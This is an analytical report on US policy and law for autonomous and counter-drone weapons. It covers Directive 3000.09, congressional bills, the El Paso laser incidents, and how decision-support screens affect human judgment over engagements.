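The table applies the directive's wording to typical cases. The department may classify real weapons differently, and it does not publish its decisions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would have to. Congress has since required an annual report to its defence committees, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

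The directive does not define "time-critical", so the department could apply the term to a slow drone that gives the operator four minutes to respond as well as to a jet drone that gives none. A quadcopter filming over the fence may not be attacking anybody, and on a narrow reading the exemption would not cover a gun that fired at it automatically. But the crew often cannot tell a filming drone from an armed one.

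Lasers and high-powered microwaves are hard to classify because they don't destroy a drone by impact, and the directive does not specify whether burning an airframe until it crashes counts as non-lethal force. The classification matters if the department wants to leave a laser running unsupervised. It makes little difference at a staffed base with an officer on watch, where the local-defence exemption would cover the laser anyway.

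An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. The tests, the legal review, the training and the judgment standard still apply, and acquisition rules must require programmes to record why the weapon is exempt. Senior regional commanders need specific approval before they let units use it in other ways. Sending the automatic gun off the base with a foot patrol would require that approval, even if the gun, the software and the drones stayed the same.

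### How officials describe the directive

Officials have described US policy on autonomous weapons as stricter than it is. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini interpreted it as requiring a person to be "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement", according to ASDNews. The version then in force was the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), amended in 2017. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* finds that this version did not require a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in department policy. The 2012 text already let supervised weapons fire on their own at objects attacking crewed bases and ships.

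Pelini's phrase "at some point" could include the order to switch the weapon on. He may also have been thinking of the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire, which commanders can make stricter than the directive. Those rules are often secret, so outsiders cannot check what they required of counter-drone crews in 2021.

The department's statement of June 2026 is harder to defend. An official told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such sentence. It defines weapons that need no further intervention by an operator, sets out how officials may approve them, and exempts some non-lethal ones from the review even if nobody supervises them. The directive gives more support to the official's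 statement that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. It requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the revision was "not a major policy change". The Congressional Research Service also corrects news reports that American policy bans lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The two readings are compatible because such weapons need senior approval and the department has not announced approving any.

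*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports an October finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the Defense Department's own AI guidelines. The finding is relevant to the directive, which requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, but it does not show that any weapon skipped a required review.

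### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version of the directive. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and requires a review every year after that.

The memorandum mainly aims to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for "rigorous oversight" and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. An officer on the loop could do that, so the definition does not imply that anyone must approve each engagement. The memorandum does not mention the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

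As of 8 December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department does not appear to have published an updated directive. It may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest available to people outside government, who cannot know what an update has changed or will change.

In the summer, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the central role of people into law. His confidence seems reasonable for a gun that might hit its own side's aircraft, since its users would suffer from the errors, but commanders have less self-interest in avoiding errors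 that harm only others.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write such a law in its June draft of the annual defence authorization act. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) links the wider interest in Congress to unease over the administration's changes to AI policy. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March, his department took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

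The committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Both phrases are broad, and NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what the judgment would look like. The accompanying requirements are more concrete. Operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its action. The system must have a fail-safe way to take manual control and must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

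The directive now allows a fully autonomous weapon to operate without supervision if senior officials approve it. The bill would make supervision a general requirement for the systems it covers. A supervised gun at a staffed base would need little change, but a jammer left to run by itself might need someone able to watch and stop it. The records would also help investigators see, after a friendly drone goes down, whether the software misread the track or the operator approved the wrong one.

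The bill would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and NOTUS reports that the department would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Near misses are especially useful in air defence because they can reveal the same identification errors as shootdowns. The German frigate, for example, misidentified an American MQ-9 and fired at it twice, but both shots missed.

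According to Liang, the committee largely endorsed the department's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of them. The committee's bill would also put the existing senior review into law and require the department's office for operational testing to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The bill would forbid the use of AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also quotes a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill leaves open what counts as "appropriate", so that ban could still permit an automatic gun that a commander had switched on beforehand.

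The House committee's less detailed version directed the department to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, but left it more discretion. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the next day, according to BillTrack50, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the measure. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had not yet settled everything. The June clauses were therefore still proposals, and the final act may not use their wording.

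The U.S. House of Representatives' new bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. It treats autonomy as something to standardise, at least for this kind of weapon.

### Duties under the law of war

Whatever Congress decides, the department's lawyers must review each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon for consistency with the law of war. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out the relevant duties most fully. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding. Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain are parties. The protocol defines an attack as violence against an adversary, whether in offense or defense, so a crew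 that shoots down an enemy drone in wartime has duties to civilians. Outside armed conflict, domestic law governs, including the rules on who may bring down a drone over the United States.

Distinction means directing attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An explosive drone flying at a barracks is clearly a military objective. A journalist's quadcopter near the same barracks is a civilian object unless someone is using it for military purposes, even if it is the same model the enemy flies. Software that recognises only the model could not tell the journalist's quadcopter from the enemy's.

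Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A gun crew that brings a Shahed down on a block of flats to save an empty hangar may have broken this rule, even though the drone was a lawful target. Software can estimate where the wreckage will fall and how many people live there. Weighing their lives against the hangar is a different kind of task, because the hangar's value depends on the commander's plan.

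Attackers must also take all feasible precautions. They have to verify the target, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If an operator can call off an interceptor in flight, they can cancel the attack later than they could with a shell. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, including the time available. An operator with 165 seconds can ask an airport about an unknown track, but one with six seconds cannot. A shortage of time can favour automation if software identifies targets more reliably than a hurried person. But it does not excuse every hasty shot, because it may have been feasible to improve radar coverage or close an air corridor beforehand.

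These duties fall on people. The rule on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the protocol does not require a person to approve each shot. In the American view, a commander can make the necessary judgments when ordering a weapon into use. Those judgments can become outdated while the weapon is operating. A commander who decides at midnight that automatic fire over empty fields is proportionate has not considered the risk to an evacuation helicopter that might cross those fields at 3 a.m.

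The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has argued since 2021 that users of autonomous weapons must be able to foresee and limit the weapons' effects. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and under supervision. A gun that fires at Shahed-type drones in closed airspace over a desert base would come close to meeting these conditions, but the same gun in central Kyiv would not, because of the civilians below. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the American directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks, though it credited the department with being serious about having a policy.

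### "Meaningful human control" and the talks in Geneva

Many governments and campaigners prefer another standard, "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. It has no agreed definition either, but its supporters generally mean that a person should understand what the weapon will do in a particular setting, have enough information to judge the attack, and be able to intervene. American officials have preferred "judgment" because "control" suggests that someone must operate the weapon by hand.

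The standards of human judgment and meaningful human control give different answers for some counter-drone systems. Suppose a commander switches on an automatic gun, and the officer on watch has three seconds to stop each burst. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force. Whether the officer has meaningful control depends on how much he or she can understand and do in three seconds. If the software doesn't show why it selected a track, the officer can stop the gun but has little basis for deciding when to. Anyone who defends this arrangement as meaningful control has to rely on the limits the commander set earlier, which makes the two standards similar again.

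Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal expert group since 2017. A text that the group's chair circulated during the later talks combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security blames the lack of a ban partly on disagreement over how to define these weapons. In November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, but they still disagree over whether the rules should be legally binding.

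The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. It has also promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Russia has resisted binding rules and says existing law is enough.

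China has supported a narrow ban. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The features it listed include that people cannot intervene at any point during the task or stop the weapon once it has started, so an automatic gun with an off switch does not fit the description. France, Germany and several other European states have favoured banning weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulating the rest. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations, by the research service's count, want to ban lethal autonomous weapons before they spread.

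Supervised defences that fire only at drones are among the weapons least likely to be banned, because the narrower proposals cover machines that attack people or that nobody can stop. Governments will still have to decide whether a weapon counts as supervised when the officer overseeing it has three seconds to react. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia alone could block a binding text.

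## Who may order a drone brought down over the United States

Permission to bring down a drone over the United States has to come from statute, because a drone is legally an aircraft, and federal law generally makes it a crime to destroy an aircraft or intercept its communications. Directive 3000.09 limits what a weapon may do by itself but doesn't authorize anyone to fire. Since 2025 the government has tried to speed up domestic counter-drone defence mainly by changing who has permission to act and how long it takes to get.

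A policy can speed up a defence in several independent ways. Letting a local commander decide saves the minutes it takes to consult a headquarters. Removing approvals required before a weapon reaches a base can save months, but it gives the operator no extra time once a drone appears. Letting a machine decide saves the last few seconds an operator would take.

### What limited commanders before December 2025

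In December 2016, Congress gave the military authority to act against drones over the United States under section 130i. The current text in the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, allows the Secretary of Defense, and personnel whom the secretary authorises, to track a drone, intercept its control signals, warn its operator, jam it, take it over or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. They may do so only to counter a threat to a "covered" facility or asset, including the people there.

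Section 130i covers a site only if the department has identified it through a risk assessment and the site directly serves a mission on the law's list. Until December 2025 the list had nine missions, including nuclear deterrence, missile defence and special operations. Bases with other missions still had the right to defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Section 130i therefore matters most for drones whose purpose is unclear, such as one that circles a runway for an hour and leaves.

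The department's own rules added limits, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). The inspectors visited ten sites where drones had intruded and found more than 20 policy documents, most secret and some contradictory. As of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the armed services kept lists of covered sites that did not match. A 2020 memorandum required a base to buy, field and test its equipment before it could apply for permission to use it. A large share of installations had no such permission. At the Navy's shipbuilding office in Newport News, Virginia, the guards were contractors, whom the law did not then authorise to operate counter-drone equipment.

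Commanders who did have permission could engage a drone only inside the base's "fence line", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’*. A crew that identified a threat two kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, would have had to wait 40 seconds and then bring it down over the base. A faster operator or better software could not have shortened that wait.

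Getting permission to bring drones down also appears to have been a bigger problem than facing too many at once. Reported incursions over American military installations rose from 230 in the year to September 2024 to about 420 in the following year. That is little more than one a day across the whole country, although some reportedly involved coordinated groups.

### The December 2025 guidance and the defence act

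Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on 8 December 2025. It replaced about ten memoranda, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a two-page Department of War fact sheet. Commanders may now act beyond the fence line, though the fact sheet gives no maximum distance. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that commanders were expected to coordinate any action outside the fence line.

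Under the guidance, commanders are also to consider the "totality of circumstances" when deciding whether a drone is a threat. The fact sheet does not list those circumstances, but a commander might reasonably consider the drone's route, the time of day, earlier flights and whether the operator responded to a warning. The department wrote that it "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria" because it trusted commanders and wanted to give them flexibility. It gave them 60 days to write procedures for their bases.

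Unauthorised surveillance of a covered site now counts as a threat in itself. Crews no longer have to decide whether a quadcopter near the fence is armed or only filming, which was one of their hardest questions, because either could justify action. They still have to establish that the flight is unauthorised. Ross, the director of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, went further than the fact sheet by calling unauthorised flights a surveillance threat even before they cross the perimeter, a description that could cover a lost hobbyist's drone.

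The authority to decide which sites are covered also moved down to the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. This was less of a change than the announcement suggested, because the DoD Office of Inspector General found that a 2018 memorandum had already delegated the secretary's responsibilities under section 130i to the services, which then applied the law differently. The larger change was the discretion given to base commanders.

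Ten days after Hegseth signed the guidance, the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 amended the law. It added trained contractors to the people the secretary may authorise, which addressed the problem at Newport News. It also added two missions to the list of nine. One covers the security of any other defence site closed to the public, if the secretary certifies it as critical to national defence. The other covers helping officials respond to incidents involving nuclear, chemical or similar weapons. The authority expires at the end of 2030. Congress also extended counter-drone powers to some state and local police forces, if their officers have the required training.

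Ross's task force helps the services put all this into practice. Hegseth created it in August 2025 to replace a smaller counter-drone office and gave it broader powers to buy equipment and coordinate policy. It does not command the defence of individual bases. In April 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General opened an evaluation of how far the services had followed the task force's guidance, announced in *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026).

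### The laser at Fort Bliss

Fort Bliss is an Army base beside the airport in El Paso, Texas. On 9 February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) personnel used a military laser there against what they thought was a drug cartel's drone. The target turned out to be one or more metallic party balloons. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* cites a Wall Street Journal report that in January Hegseth had approved lending the laser to CBP.

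The government has not published who at the scene ordered the shot or what the sensors showed. Crews in Iraq and Syria could often tell drones from balloons by their tracks, so the information needed to avoid the mistake may have been available. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the beam did not hit anything, whereas DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that it brought the balloons down.

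Late on 10 February the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for civil aviation safety, ordered the airspace within ten miles of El Paso closed for ten days. It lifted the order after about eight hours, following White House intervention, according to *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026). Airlines cancelled 14 flights, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The city's mayor said medical evacuations had to go to hospitals about 40 miles away.

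The FAA had not finished reviewing the laser's safety when CBP used it, and had planned to discuss the weapon with the Pentagon later that month. Accounts differ on whether the FAA had notice of the plan to fire, but notice would not have replaced the review. An official told ABC News that CBP had used the laser without telling the FAA, according to *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026). Flying Magazine's *Anti-Drone Laser Test Prompted El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026) reports that sources told CBS News the FAA had received notice.

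The administration publicly gave a different explanation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the Pentagon had responded to an incursion by cartel drones, but officials offered no evidence. He later said that closing the airspace was not a mistake and that he did not think poor communication had caused the problems. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still pressing for an official report (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

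The episode is an imperfect test of the December guidance because CBP belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Section 130i lets the Defense Secretary authorise only his own department's personnel and contractors, while a separate law lets Homeland Security act against drones in consultation with the FAA. CBP's authority to use the weapon Hegseth gave it therefore probably did not come from Section 130i. It is not clear that a base commander with wide discretion was involved, and giving commanders more discretion would not have supplied the missing safety review.

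In a second incident later that month, soldiers used the laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The agency had launched it without telling the military task force at the border. A joint government statement described it as a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. The FAA closed more of the surrounding airspace, though this did not affect commercial flights.

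The friendly drone failed procedural identification because nobody had given the soldiers its flight plan. An automatic weapon with the same information could have made the same mistake more quickly. The December guidance had already authorised agencies to share drone tracks and sensor data more widely, but CBP still had to tell the soldiers about its flight. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the committee that oversees the FAA, said that "coordination fell far below what should have happened".

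### Testing the laser's automatic shut-off

In March the FAA and the task force tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it for up to eight seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 and found no structural damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether this would prevent the laser from firing. At one point the laser shut down because it had picked up the signal of an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles from the range, though the testers did not realise this at first.

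An executive of the manufacturer, AeroVironment, said in a company post quoted in C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026) that when the operator presses "fire", the laser fires only if the system passes every check. The checks include whether the beam points away from protected zones and whether the system has locked onto a target. They make an accident with an airliner less likely, but they could still allow the laser to fire at a party balloon in an otherwise empty sky.

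On 10 April the two agencies announced an agreement on using the laser along the border. The FAA (2026) concluded that the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft" and promised to assess other systems used in the United States in the same way from the start. The agencies did not release the agreement's text. According to C4ISRNET, the agreement does not appear to settle who has the final say when the military, CBP and the FAA all have jurisdiction.

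The laser has since gone into regular use. In September, military officials said it had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity at the border had fallen by 75% over the same period (CBS News, 2026). Two weeks is too short to tell whether smugglers had given up or were waiting.

Gallegos (2026) reports in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* that in October the government restricted drone flights below 400 feet in a strip reaching 1.15 miles north of the border. With fewer private drones in the strip, soldiers can judge an unknown drone more quickly. But they cannot learn from the restriction which government drones are flying, the information that was missing at Fort Hancock.

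### Faster approvals

Hegseth's next measure dealt with the delay before a weapon reaches a base. His memorandum of 28 September 2026, released on 2 October, targets four barriers. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) gives the details from the department's release:

- **Authority to operate.** This is the approval a system needs before it can run on military networks. A single process for the whole department is meant to cut the time from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed their tests.
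- **Radio spectrum.** Jammers, radars and control links need permission to transmit. The department's chief information officer must recommend ways to speed this up.
- **Weapons safety.** The services may not repeat a safety review of the same equipment for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- **Legal review.** Lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the information they need.

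If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office, but the release does not provide for automatic approval. Officials who refuse a request must send their reasons in writing to Task Force 401. Officials should use temporary or conditional approvals where tests support a finding of low or manageable risk.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, which instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The September version had already told officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The correction was minor. It removed references to a deputy general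 counsel and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead.

The recording duty has a good reason behind it, since an official who refuses a jammer rarely has to answer for the drone it might have stopped, and a written record makes that consequence visible. But the duty also pressures officials to approve, and the release describes no matching record of the risks of approving too early. At El Paso, the consequences of using a weapon before its safety review was complete fell largely on airline passengers and patients. The amended section 130i requires public reports on whether the military destroyed drones "properly or improperly", but these can only record mistakes after they happen.

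The memorandum does not change the rules for engaging a drone, including those under section 130i. A base might receive its jammer six months earlier but would still use it under the same orders.

### The November agreement on civilian safety

On 9 November the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a memorandum of understanding on testing and using counter-drone equipment around civilian aircraft. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems, supply data on any hazards it finds and suggest ways to reduce them. If it is still not satisfied, it may take its own protective measures, "including restricting airspace", according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

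The agreement preserves the FAA's most disruptive option, closing airspace, which it used at El Paso. The timing should change, however. If the agencies settle the safety of a laser months in advance, the FAA has less reason to shut an airport after someone fires it. Liam McKenna, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, said that the reviews would eventually produce a list of approved technologies. He also said that the agreement deals with each department's role, but that anyone who wants the text must file a freedom of information request (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input on real-world threat*). People outside government therefore cannot tell whether the agreement settles who has the final say over a shot.

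Section 130i gives the FAA no veto over military action. If the Transportation Secretary warns that the military's methods would harm civil aviation safety, the Defense Secretary must consult on reducing the harm, but both secretaries keep their own powers. The military must also notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in American airspace, according to *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026). So the agencies could still disagree as they did in February, with the military ready to fire and the FAA ready to close the airspace.

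At the forum where McKenna spoke, Ross warned officials not to confuse "a sense of vulnerability with a sense of threat". He urged them to work out what they needed to protect, and from what, before buying equipment. The same warning applies to a commander deciding whether to fire at an unidentified object.

### Whether any of these documents lets a machine decide

The December guidance gives more authority to people closer to the drone. The defence act expands who may hold that authority and where they may use it. The autumn memorandum removes or shortens approvals before fielding, and the November agreement organises the safety reviews that remain. None of them expressly authorises a machine to decide to attack a drone.

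Section 130i names only people, and defines a contractor as "a person" who has completed training on the particular equipment they will use. The fact sheet on the December guidance refers throughout to commanders and their discretion. The department's release on the autumn memorandum mentions only one use of AI, in software that coordinates the use of radio frequencies and authorises transmissions on them.

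The law does not expressly forbid automatic action either. Suppose a base commander switches on a jammer that acts against any unidentified drone crossing the fence at night. On one reading, switching it on is the commander's action, and section 130i covers it. On a stricter reading, someone with assigned duties must decide to disrupt each drone, because the law allows only actions "necessary to mitigate the threat" and requires guidance that considers warning the operator first when practicable. A machine could send a radio warning and wait ten seconds, but judging whether jamming was necessary would be harder to automate. The text does not settle which reading is right.

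The discretion in the December guidance also makes automation harder in one respect. A commander can apply a phrase like "totality of circumstances" directly, but before software can apply it, someone has to specify which circumstances count and how much weight each one gets. A base could do this in its local procedures, for example by defining a threat as any drone without a scheduled flight that stays within a kilometre of the runway for more than two minutes. The commander would then give up, in advance, some of the flexibility the department deliberately left in the policy.

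For the border laser, the government has accepted a machine decision only when that decision is not to fire. The automatic shut-off can override the operator, and the FAA relied partly on it when assessing the laser's safety. A mistaken shut-off lets a drone escape, which matters little if the drone is carrying drugs across a desert but could matter a great deal if it is carrying explosives towards a barracks.

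Faster approvals may still bring automatic weapons to American bases sooner, because a gun that can fire by itself must pass the same network, spectrum, safety and legal checks as one that cannot. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is not one of the four barriers the memorandum lists, but that directive already exempts many supervised defences at staffed bases. A commander at such a base could therefore receive a weapon with an automatic mode through the faster process, and would then have to decide under the broad December guidance whether to turn that mode on.

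## Where decision support ends and machine decision begins

A commander who turns on a gun's automatic mode knows that it will fire by itself. With that mode off, a person must approve the shot, but software may already have picked the target, matched a weapon to it and shown both on a screen. Whether the person who approves the shot has decided anything depends on what they could see, how long they had, and what would have happened if they had not approved it.

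In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare how autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can cause unintended harm. If the software mistakes a helicopter for a drone, an autonomous weapon fires at the helicopter, whereas a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the mistake and acts on it.

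They add that a system's role can depend on its configuration, rules of engagement and commander, citing Patriot's manual and automatic modes. Any test therefore has to look at how a crew uses the system as well as at the hardware.

### Four tests for an aid

The simplest test for decision support is whether a person can reject the system's output. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, places systems that offer this choice at the low end of a scale of automation. But a system with a cancel button would pass this test even if the operator had only half a second to press it. The study cautions that time pressure may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

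A stricter test is whether the person has the time and information to reject the output. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines large language models in military decisions, treats "meaningful human deliberation" as a prerequisite for human control. At a counter-drone station, deliberation requires evidence besides the recommendation. If the screen shows only "hostile, 92%", an operator who has a minute to decide still can't check the label. A camera image, the track's history and the day's flight schedule would help the operator do so.

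Commanders can also check whether people ever reject the output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that someone who relies too heavily on the software can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations. A log with no rejections would be a warning sign, though it could mean that the software was always right. Even people who reject some recommendations may not be paying attention. Suppose the software recommends 500 engagements in a year of exercises, and 10 of them are against friendly drones. An attentive operator rejects those 10. An operator who rejects 10 at random has the same 2% rejection rate but catches, on average, one mistake every five years. Commanders therefore need to know which recommendations people rejected. They could test this by slipping recordings of friendly aircraft into exercises and counting how many the crew catches.

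The remaining test is whether the system does nothing unless a person acts. This is easy to check, and a system that passes will do nothing if the operator faints, loses the data link or is too busy to act. The test does not show whether an operator who does act has thought about the decision. It also depends on inaction being neutral, which is false at a base under attack, and it does not cover machine decisions not to fire, such as the automatic shut-off on the border laser.

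### Three screens at the same station

Take again the operator with a 3 km radar, who has 30 seconds for decisions and needs 6 seconds to judge each track. The station could have any of three screens:

- **The list screen** shows the tracks. After judging one, the operator spends another 4 seconds choosing a weapon and assigning it.
- **The recommendation screen** names a target and an effector and waits for a click. The operator still needs 6 seconds to judge the track, but the weapon is ready.
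- **The countdown screen** makes the same recommendation and fires ten seconds later unless the operator stops it.

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, only the countdown screen would make the weapon autonomous. But if a single drone appears, the operator has time to judge it on any of the screens, with 4 seconds to spare even on the countdown.

The table shows how many drones the operator has time to judge if twenty appear at once. It compares the 3 km radar with one that detects drones at 10 km, which leaves the operator 170 seconds.

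| Screen | Time to judge, 3 km radar | Time to judge, 10 km radar | Drones the operator has not judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 3 drones | 17 drones | Nobody engages them |
| Recommendation | 5 drones | 28 drones | Nobody engages them, unless the operator clicks without checking |
| Countdown | 1 drone | 1 drone | The system fires at them |

With the 3 km radar, the recommendation screen leaves 1.5 seconds for each of the twenty drones. An operator who checks properly can approve at most five engagements, leaving fifteen drones to fly on towards the base, while one who clicks once a second without checking can approve all twenty in 20 seconds. Operators who expect to be attacked have a strong reason to click without checking. They can still reject a recommendation, and the system still does nothing by default, but the approval is nominal because nobody has judged whether any particular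 track is hostile. The check becomes less thorough gradually as the number of drones rises. With ten drones, the operator has 3 seconds for each, which may be enough to notice a glaring mistake but not a subtle one.

An operator who approved the drones as targets in a group would still be making a real decision about the whole raid, provided the screen showed where friendly aircraft were flying.

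On the countdown screen, a better radar doesn't give the operator more time, because the system fires after ten seconds however far away the drone is. Designers could instead end the countdown at the last moment when a shot would still work. With the 10 km radar, the operator would then have 170 seconds and could judge 28 drones, as many as on the recommendation screen. A gun that can hit only one drone at a time would have to start sooner. Even so, the length of the countdown can matter more to the operator's role than whether the screen requires a click.

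Officially, an operator facing a countdown would be "on the loop" and one clicking through recommendations would be "in the loop". Yet the operator with one drone on the countdown screen has ten seconds to prevent a mistake, while the operator with twenty recommendations has 1.5 seconds for each. The default still matters because, when the operator runs out of time, the recommendation system does not fire and the base may be hit, while the countdown system fires and may hit an aircraft that the software has mistaken for an attacker. A commander might reasonably accept the countdown in closed airspace but refuse it beside an airport.

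The best test of whether a person is making the decision is whether they have enough time and information to do so at the heaviest load the crew expects. An operator can have enough of both on a quiet night but not during a raid, even if nobody has changed the station's settings.

Official assurances about AI targeting often concern only the last step. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on an American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. Under the doctrine, AI would start some steps that a person now starts, with human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because software could open a file on a possible target, point a camera at it and reserve a weapon on its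 own initiative, then wait for a person to click. In September, critics warned at a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### How software shapes a decision in advance

On all three screens, software determines what the operator sees. Radars pick up birds, cars and trees, so the software first discards most of what they detect, for example anything slower than 5 metres per second. That threshold would also remove a quadcopter flying at walking pace. The operator can reject any track on the screen but cannot review detections that the software has already discarded.

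Ranking matters most when time is short. If the operator can judge only five of twenty tracks, the order of the list determines which five. Ranking by time to impact could put a friendly drone near the bottom, where a hurried operator would approve an attack on it without reading the entry. Ranking by the software's confidence would use up the operator's time on the most obvious attackers. Putting the doubtful tracks first would make better use of human judgment, though the nearest drones may not leave time for that.

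The wording of a recommendation can also influence the operator. "87% likely to be hostile" and "13% likely to be harmless" express the same estimate, yet people may react to them differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that this effect can lead people to take an AI's assessment for granted even when they make the whole decision themselves. A percentage may also suggest more knowledge than the software has. The operator should not read 87% as a probability unless testers have checked that about 87 of every 100 tracks with that score were hostile.

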